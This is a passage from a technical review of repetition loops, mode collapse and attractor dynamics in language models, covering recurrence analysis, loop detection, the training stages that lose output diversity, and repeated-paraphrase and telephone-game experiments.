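The graph experiments suggest why. Sampling at temperature 1 was an adequate fix when the errors were small. The model with slightly uneven branch probabilities reached the goal about 99 percent of the time, and its runs were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 tokens against 29.9). Randomness helped much less when the model had never learned the hard step. In a version where the training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, the model succeeded in 72 percent of cases at temperature 1 and averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

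The letter problem looks like the second case. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at the point where the student got stuck, and had GPT-5 check them for at least one of the insights needed for a solution. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's continuations contained such an insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. The higher temperature helped the student find the right step more often, but the step was still improbable.

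Changing the training examples worked better, at least in the graph with small errors. When the examples mildly favored branches not yet visited, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a full-scale reasoning model.

### Returning without repeating

Reasoning models can also get stuck without repeating themselves word for word. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, 18 school arithmetic problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. The model reached the answer in 28 percent of traces (a trace is the full text of one run) at temperature 0.2, 56 percent at 0.4, and 61 percent at 0.6, the developer's recommended setting. The rate fell to 22 percent at 1.0 and 1.3. No trace contained an exact loop, but at 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 traces ran out of tokens.

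The test is too small to establish much. A difference as large as the one between 0.2 and 0.6 would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, and some unfinished traces might have reached the answer with a larger limit. But DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, behaves similarly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that the model keeps re-examining an assumption it has already checked several times, which the paper calls rumination, and that it does this more on harder problems.

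Whether this counts as looping depends on the definition. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses the word only for traces that fall into recurring wording and run to the length limit, and has a separate label for excessive reconsideration without recurring wording. The rule that Pipis and colleagues use, which is based on repeated 30-token sequences, would also miss a trace that repeats the same reasoning in different words each time.

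A verbatim loop has a fixed period. If the repeated passage is 23 tokens long, every token matches the one 23 places earlier. Farid's traces have no fixed period because they return to the same step after gaps of different lengths and by different routes. Farid calls this a recurrent orbit without a period and suggests studying it with recurrence analysis.

Recurrence analysis compares every state in a run with every other. In Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, the state h(i) is the hidden state of the network's last layer at token i, and

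R(i, j) = 1 if the distance between h(i) and h(j) is at most ε, and 0 otherwise

where ε is a chosen threshold. Plotting the ones as dots on a grid reveals the pattern of returns. Suppose letters stand for states. The sequence ABCDABCDABCD gives long diagonal lines, 4 and 8 places from the main diagonal, because each stretch follows the same course as an earlier one. ABCXABCYZABC also gives diagonals, but they are short and lie 4, 5 and 9 places away. The system returns to ABC, but not on a schedule. A run that stays at A fills the grid with vertical and horizontal lines.

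Determinism is the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines of at least three dots, and laminarity is the share on vertical lines of at least three. Determinism is 100 percent for both of the 12-letter sequences, excluding the main diagonal, where every state matches itself. It therefore can't distinguish a periodic loop from irregular returns; that requires looking at the spacing of the diagonals.

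Pham and colleagues applied these measures to 3,600 traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote at temperature 0.6 while working on logic puzzles of nine sizes. They calculated the measures in a sliding window of 150 tokens and used their averages, variability and trends to predict the size of the puzzle. The predictions were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent using response length alone. Predictions from averages over the whole trace were right only 17 percent of the time, so the useful information was in how the measures changed during the trace. Length predicted whether the answer was correct just as well as the measures did (86 percent against 85).

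This shows that the pattern of returns carries some information about the task, but not that the traces have an attractor. Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the closest 10 percent of pairs count as recurrent, so even a trace that never really returned to anything would show recurrences. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also fixes the share of recurrent pairs, to make traces comparable. The method describes how returns are arranged. Separate experiments are needed to test whether traces converge from different starts and return after a disturbance. Farid leaves open whether recurrence plots could predict that a trace will run out of tokens.

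Models may reword the same statements before repeating them exactly. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) took traces that ended in repeated statements, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The sequence of clusters began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, and only later did the text repeat verbatim. Sentences opening with words like "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent just before the repetition. Duan and colleagues describe the model as caught in a "semantic attractor" at this stage. But all the clustered traces went on to loop, so we don't know how many others circle for a while and then recover. We would need to know that to measure how strong the attractor is.

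### Can we see a loop coming?

If a loop has a preliminary stage, the network's internal activity might reveal it in time to intervene. However, recognizing a loop in progress is much easier than predicting one. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) detects useless repetition in reasoning models after it has started, using a single linear classifier that compares a weighted sum of hidden-state values with a threshold. It then cuts the text and prompts the model to continue, which shortens responses considerably with little loss of quality.

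In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested prediction separately by training similar classifiers to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before a loop begins. They set the threshold so that at most 5 percent of healthy responses in a validation set triggered an alarm. For Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first alarm came before the loop in more than half of the looping responses that triggered one, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. For Mistral-7B, it usually came after the loop had started. In Apertus, the standard accuracy score for classifying whole responses was nearly perfect at every layer they tested, so it could not be used to identify which classifiers gave early warning.

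These three are ordinary chat models, so the result may not hold for long chains of thought. False alarms are also a practical problem, because only a few percent of the responses looped. If 3 in 100 loop and the classifier catches all of them, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent still produces more false alarms than correct detections.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, also look for early signs, but in layers near the network's input rather than at earlier points in time. They used manipulated images and prompts to force models, most of which accept both images and text, into loops, then compared what each layer contributed at successive points in the output. Weakening selected components of the signal in an early layer reduced loop rates by 57 percent on average. This is stronger evidence about causes than a classifier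 can give, because the intervention changed the outcome. But loops that arise without such manipulation may start differently.

### How common is looping now?

The rates from AIME at temperature 0 overstate the problem in normal use, since developers recommend higher temperatures partly to avoid loops. Duan and colleagues tested a wider range of models under more typical settings. They used AIME 2025 and LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks they designed to provoke loops. The LoopBench tasks include long calculations, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of statements.

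| Model | AIME 2025, all loops | LoopBench, digits | LoopBench, statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat model) | 3.3% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | 0% | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Loops of digits occurred in every kind of model, while loops of statements were mostly a problem of open reasoning models. Reasoning models therefore share the older kind of loop with other language models, and many also repeat the same argument. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size. The two results are compatible because Pipis and colleagues compared sizes within a family, whereas the models Duan and colleagues compared also differed in training.

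Looping was rare in the closed models from Google and Anthropic by early 2026. Neither looped on AIME or on a sample of graduate-level questions, and both looped in about 5 percent of tasks chosen to cause looping. Both models date from 2025 and have successors, so these rates are an outdated guide to the newest models. They are also weak evidence about agents, which take many steps and use outside tools. A tool's result might break a loop by adding new text to the context, but an agent that keeps retrying a failed action may get the same error message each time. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger.

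## Is mode collapse an attractor or only a narrow range of answers?

Unlike the loops described so far, which arise within a single text, mode collapse appears only when we compare many texts. A model with mode collapse gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same open question in a new conversation. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) popularized the term for language models.

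The post compares OpenAI's davinci, which had only learned to predict text, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept answering "Are bugs real?" by saying there was no one answer, often giving a token more than 99 percent probability, while davinci's answers varied. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

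The post's original title attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. janus corrected the post after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in an RLHF model, so RLHF is not necessary for mode collapse. It also found some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output than base models, which have had no post-training.

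The post also made the stronger claim that the favored answers are attractors. Most later studies measured only how narrow the range of answers is.

### One model repeats itself, and different models agree

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

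They found that the average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Repetition within one model doesn't imply similarity between models, or the reverse. If each model kept giving the same answer, but that answer differed from model to model, a user could get variety by switching models.

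A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this only illustrates the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter baseline in the same data by comparing answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of same-model pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is still real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

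Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the responses from 43 of the original models, 90 percent compared time to a river and only 3 percent to weaving, and the rest were spread over many rare alternatives. This is still a very narrow range, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people or merely reflect them.

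In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared model answers with human answers. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each answered by about three volunteers, and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 23 open models.

| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
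| From different people | 0.657 |

Comparing the first row with the third is unfair because one person asked 50 times might also repeat themselves. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Model answers were about four times as long as human ones. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between same-model and human answers, but Davey and colleagues did not report this check for answers from different models.

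Other tasks give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than human-written stories did. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked six models from three families to list words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three families.

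### How a taste for familiar text could narrow answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, an answer's reward depends partly on how typical it is:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to answer y, which serves as a measure of familiarity, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. RLHF seeks a high reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a strength called β. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The familiarity term contributes a factor of p(y) raised to the power α/β, so the new probabilities are proportional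 to

p(y)^γ · exp(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the original distribution raised to a power above 1 and renormalized.

Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sharpening at power 2 squares these to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides by their sum, 0.38, to give new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At power 4, they are about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The chance that two independent samples give the same joke rises from 38 percent to 50 percent at power 2 and 76 percent at power 4. Two different models would agree equally often if both started from the same probabilities. Sharpening can therefore produce both repetition within a model and agreement between models, provided that the base models already had similar preferences.

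Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

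This is evidence for the bias, but it doesn't show how much the bias narrows a real model's range of answers. Correctness is only part of quality, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't insert 0.57 into the formula to get γ.

A model's range of answers can narrow even if raters don't prefer familiar answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF greatly overrepresents the majority's preferences when people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model finds both equally likely. In the standard model of preferences, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 for A become 1.5^(1/β) to 1 in the trained model, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the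 base model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98 percent of the time.

Sharpening also can't explain everything in the original post. Raising probabilities to a power leaves their order unchanged, but the most likely numbers for text-davinci-002 were different from those for davinci, and the two rankings had no apparent correlation. Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety either. At 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. janus concluded that the further training had done something more complicated than lower the temperature.

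### Asking for several answers at once

If post-training mainly sharpens the model's probabilities, the less typical answers should still be available. To recover them, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. They argue that this works because the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set, whereas the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the US states this way, their averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

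In creative writing, the method raised diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human raters also noticed the difference. They scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
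| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain from verbalized sampling came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. On questions with many short correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or somewhat worse.

Asking for a list shows that a model with narrow default answers can still produce others. It doesn't show why the defaults became narrow, since a list would help under almost any explanation. Rewording the request can also help, though perhaps less than the similarity scores suggest. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings became much more varied and the most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers. But the effective number of distinct ideas,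 a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 per topic, which could be due to chance.

### Which stage of training loses the variety?

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using either RLHF or a more direct method called DPO. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The explanation based on raters' taste applies most directly to preference training.

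But much of the variety disappears earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45 percent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 21 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 11 percent after preference training, while with verbalized sampling it stayed around 30 percent. Choosing highly rated examples for fine-tuning could introduce the raters' taste at this stage, as it may have done in text-davinci-002, but the formula doesn't describe that process.

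Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

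| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

Think was trained on the output of just two other models and lost most of its variety at once. Instruct was trained on more sources and lost more of its variety later, even though its fine-tuning started from the already narrow Think model. The training data therefore seem to matter as much as the method. Making Think answer without its reasoning notes did not restore the variety, so the notes were not keeping the answers alike.

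Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 38 percent on another, but 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. Keeping variety can also mean lower quality. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but solved only 50 to 61 percent of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

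The preferences may predate all of these stages. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors unrelated to the test topics. The resulting model still had a favorite comparison for four of the five test topics, including a river for time. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and used a river in 48 percent of its answers. When they instead added an example of a comparison the model already favored, that comparison became much more common.

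Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because the model learned an implausible comparison after five to seven copies of the example. Still, preferences from pretraining would help explain why different companies' models agree, since those models learned from much of the same text.

The chat format may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turns from the model's make the answers less varied, even at high temperature.

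### Separate samples have no trajectory

In nearly all of these measurements, each answer starts from the same prompt in a new context, so no answer affects the next, and shuffling the answers would not change the similarity scores. The answers are like rolls of a die weighted to land on six 87 percent of the time. A six after a two is not a return to six, because the rolls are independent.

A narrow distribution isn't enough to pass the convergence or return tests. The convergence test starts one system from different texts, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave different systems the same text, so agreement between those systems isn't convergence in this sense.

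A single answer has a trajectory, since each token depends on the ones before it, and janus looked for attractors there. With greedy decoding, text-davinci-002's answer about whether bugs are real ended by leaving the question to the individual. janus changed words partway through the answer and let the model continue. The ending was almost the same after one small edit. A larger edit, which inserted the idea that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", still led to a final sentence identical to the original. At least one other edit led to a different ending, in which bugs were probably real.

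This experiment is much closer to the return test than any similarity score, and greedy decoding rules out chance. But the experiment involved only a few hand-picked edits to one answer. The question also stayed in the context throughout, so the model may have returned to the same ending because it was still answering the same question.

The post's wedding-party example comes closer to convergence. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told janus that OpenAI had once accidentally trained a model too strongly toward positive text, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the plot led there naturally, but at least once the model ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The prompts came from a collection of fiction, so the starting points differed. If the account is accurate, the wedding party had a very large basin of attraction, while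 text-davinci-002 had different endings for different kinds of prompt. But this is a secondhand anecdote without counts, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never studied it further.

Some researchers use "mode collapse" for what happens within one text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, apply it to repetition loops and gradual loss of variety during generation, when the model's internal state stays in a small region. This claim is about the trajectory of a single generation, so similar answers across separate samples are not evidence for it.

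A narrow distribution can produce an attractor when a model's output is fed back as its input. In a loop with three possible themes, for example, each new text might keep the current theme with probability 0.6 and switch to each of the others with probability 0.2. A theme would then last 2.5 rounds on average. If we narrow the distribution by raising these probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing, the chance of keeping the theme rises to 0.976 and a theme lasts more than 40 rounds on average, which makes each theme a metastable state. If weddings were instead the most likely next theme regardless of the current one, most runs would end up there.

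High confidence doesn't guarantee that a loop settles. A model that is counting upward assigns almost all of its probability to the correct next number at each step, yet its output never settles. Whether a loop settles depends on how each output affects the next, and measuring that requires experiments that feed outputs back in as inputs, such as repeated rewriting or conversations between models.

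## What happens when a model rewrites its own output again and again?

Repeated rewriting is the simplest experiment in which one output affects the next. The model receives an instruction and a text, produces a new text, and then receives the same instruction with the new text instead of the old one. In this replace loop, the latest text is the entire state, so under greedy decoding, once a text repeats exactly, the same sequence of texts repeats indefinitely. This makes such loops the clearest way to look for attractors using outputs alone.

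In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite opening sentences from books, film scripts and news articles, including "We begin with a prologue." With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start" in the first round, changed it back in the second, and kept alternating. Llama-3.1-8B never returned to the original wording and alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue." Both are 2-cycles, but the original sentence is part of Qwen's cycle and only in the basin of Llama's. Most greedy runs reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds.

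### Fifteen rounds of paraphrase

Exact repeats are rarer when a model samples its output, so Wang and colleagues looked for approximate ones. They collected 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs by human writers, along with 400 Chinese sentences. Six open models from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, paraphrased the English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model produced ten candidates at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9, and the most probable candidate became the next input.

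To compare two versions, they used the edit distance d, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They scaled it so that 0 means identical. Their periodicity score compares each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.72 for Llama-3-8B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A score of 0.83 means versions two rounds apart differed by 0.17 on average, while a direct paraphrase in the paragraph experiments differed from its source by 0.68.

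A high score can indicate a 2-cycle, but a text that stopped changing would also score 1. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other round. For all the models, the resulting grid looked like a checkerboard, with even rounds resembling each other and odd rounds doing the same. The grids and scores are averages over many texts, so they show that alternation is typical but not what share of texts alternate.

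One example is a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7 of GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, it "acts as a protection to stop" a simple majority from "overpowering" the minority. Round 9 returns to the wording of round 7 but keeps the word "simple", which round 8 had added. The paraphrases alternate between two small groups of wordings, with some drift within each group.

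The models' paraphrases became more predictable over successive rounds. The perplexity of each new paraphrase, given the previous version, fell quickly to a low level. Wang and colleagues also calculated a reverse perplexity, which measures how hard it would be for the model to produce the earlier version from the later one. It started high, because a human writer's wording is hard to guess from a paraphrase, and then fell to about the same level. By then, the model could easily have produced either version from the other. The candidates within a round also became more alike, so sampling added little variation.

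### Why two wordings and not one?

Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by the reversibility of the task. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The instruction probably also matters, because asking for a paraphrase discourages the model from returning the text unchanged, which leaves two states as the shortest possible cycle. A further experiment supports this explanation. The period rose from two to three when the model also saw the previous version and had to produce something different from both.

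If this is right, an instruction that allows the model to leave a good text unchanged should produce fixed points instead. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, improving the writing while preserving the content. At temperature 0, the model returned every abstract unchanged at least once, on average after 2.6 rounds.

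Wang and colleagues attribute their cycles to self-reinforcement, but this can't be quite the same mechanism that causes repetition loops, because that one depends on earlier copies in the context. In a replace loop, the model never sees the earlier rounds, so the cycles must come from its fixed preferences among wordings. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about code. When a model repeatedly improved the names in a program, it sometimes went back and forth among a few similar names, even though each request was independent of the last.

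Tasks other than paraphrase gave similar scores on paragraphs:

| Task | Periodicity score τ |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.80 |
| Simplify | 0.83 |
| Polish | 0.86 |
| Make informal, then formal | 0.65 |
| Translate into Chinese, then back into English | 0.87 |

In the last two tasks the instruction alternates, so a period of two is partly built in. The translation score also shows that the loop returned to nearly the same English text after each pass through Chinese.

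### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt the paraphrase loop in several ways. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature to as high as 1.5 increased the differences between versions, but the checkerboard pattern remained, and still higher temperatures produced nonsense. The cycle also persisted when they chose at random among four wordings of the instruction in each round, and when they alternated among four models from three companies. Paraphrases written by other models even became more predictable to Llama-3-8B over successive rounds, which suggests that the models tend to choose similar wording, much as they often give the same answers to open questions.

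Other changes weakened the cycle without eliminating it:

| Change to the loop | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction demands varied vocabulary and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms replace 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Word swaps in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The experiments in the last three rows come close to a return test, because the experimenters disturbed the text and the loop mostly returned to its pattern. But the disturbances were small, and replacing the whole text would only have restarted the loop.

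The convergence test is also incomplete. Different sentences end in different cycles, which is expected if the paraphrases preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues did not test whether loops started from several human wordings of the same sentence reach the same cycle, which would be the informative comparison.

When the loop continued from the least predictable of the ten candidates instead of the most probable, periodicity fell, but the text lost more of its meaning. Picking a candidate at random also reduced periodicity, with less loss of meaning. The original procedure, which always kept the most probable candidate, had therefore removed much of the randomness that sampling normally adds.

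### What sampling noise leaves uncertain

Geng and colleagues allowed more randomness. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences for 500 rounds at temperature 0.7, taking one sample per round and counting only exact matches as repeats. The average run had produced 24 to 31 distinct sentences after 50 rounds and 104 to 163 after 500, depending on the source of the texts. Between 66 and 76 percent of the runs were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds, and only 5 to 11 percent had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

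After the first 50 rounds of these runs, only about 18 to 29 percent of rounds produced a sentence that was new to the run. Most of the others returned to a core of about ten sentences. This looks like the ball in a well that random kicks keep in motion, because the text stays near a few wordings but doesn't settle on any of them. Geng and colleagues found that the runs had still not reached a stationary regime after 500 rounds, so we don't know whether the core would eventually change.

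The two studies are compatible because Geng and colleagues treat a sentence with one new word as a new state, while Wang and colleagues treat it as nearly the same state. But 15 rounds are too few to tell a lasting 2-cycle from one that slowly drifts.

Noise also makes fixed points hard to confirm, because a text that comes back unchanged in one round may still change in a later one. At the default temperature, 94 percent of the abstracts that Wu and colleagues revised came back unchanged at least once, yet 44 percent changed in the tenth and last round. The average edit shrank quickly over the first few rounds towards a floor of about 0.7 percent of the text. Even at temperature 0, 8 percent of the abstracts changed in the last round after an earlier round had left them unchanged. A deterministic process would have kept returning the same text, so the service must have given different outputs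 for the same input.

Small changes can also add up. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. With Thai as the intermediate language, Llama-3.1-8B had turned the lorry into a bus by round 10. By round 100, the story was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Documents lost facts much more slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch. Since a replace loop discards the original, it can recover a lost fact only by chance.

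### Loops that rewrite programs

When the output is a computer program, researchers can test each version for correctness. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) took 800 solutions to programming-contest problems, some correct and some not, and had models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them. With greedy decoding, they stopped each run as soon as a program reappeared.

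Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entered cycles more often, and the cycles were longer, when it could replace only one passage per round than when it rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, while a single edit often requires another edit to compensate. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so an attractor state evidently isn't always a good solution. In runs that began with a correct program, the single-passage method broke a working program in 29 percent of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6 percent.

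Some of the fixed points had a trivial cause in the software around the model. If the model asked to replace a passage that did not exist, the software left the program unchanged, and greedy decoding then produced the same failed request at every later step.

These tasks all ask the model to preserve something, so we might expect the text to stay close to where it began. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked for change instead. In their main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite altered a short program 300 times at temperature 1, and every valid alteration became the next input. They compared the programs' structures by ignoring details such as which way the program turns. In 87 percent of runs, more than 93 percent of the alterations produced a structure that had already appeared in that run.

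Any method of rewriting code could produce such repeats when the programming language is small. Gurkan and colleagues therefore ran the same loop with a traditional mutation program, which replaces a random part of the code with randomly generated code. That loop showed no comparable convergence, so the narrowing came mainly from the model. The paraphrase experiments have no such control.

### The telephone game

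In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced a research version, the transmission chain, in 1932. Anthropologists and psychologists later used such chains to study how culture changes. In a line of work that goes back to Dan Sperber's writing in the 1980s, they argue that people tend to alter stories and customs in particular directions as they pass them on. Over many retellings, these changes can lead different versions towards the same stable form, called a cultural attractor. Researchers define the term differently, but it usually refers to the forms that such changes are most likely to produce.

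*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of people. The study started from 20 human-written texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments) and passed each through 50 rounds, with five runs per text. It tested six models with three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Each round in a chain used a fresh copy of the same model and, under all three instructions, passed on only the new text, so this is a replace loop.

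The researchers tracked four properties of the text instead of its exact wording. Toxicity, from 0 to 1, is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity, from −1 to 1, is based on the emotional tone of the words. Difficulty estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

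final = I + s · initial

The attractor's position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.6 and s is 0.2 for positivity. The position is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the strength is 0.8. A text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.5 after 50 rounds. Another 50 rounds would take it to 0.7, and 50 more to 0.74. If s were 1 and I were 0, every text would keep its initial value and there would be no attraction.

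By this measure, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the calculation yields an attractor whenever s lies between −1 and 1. Strength measures how little the final value depends on the initial one. A model that ignored its input and wrote something random each time would get the maximum strength of 1, however much its outputs varied. The line also gives only one estimated position, so it can't represent the final positivity values for the two Llama models, which formed two separate peaks.

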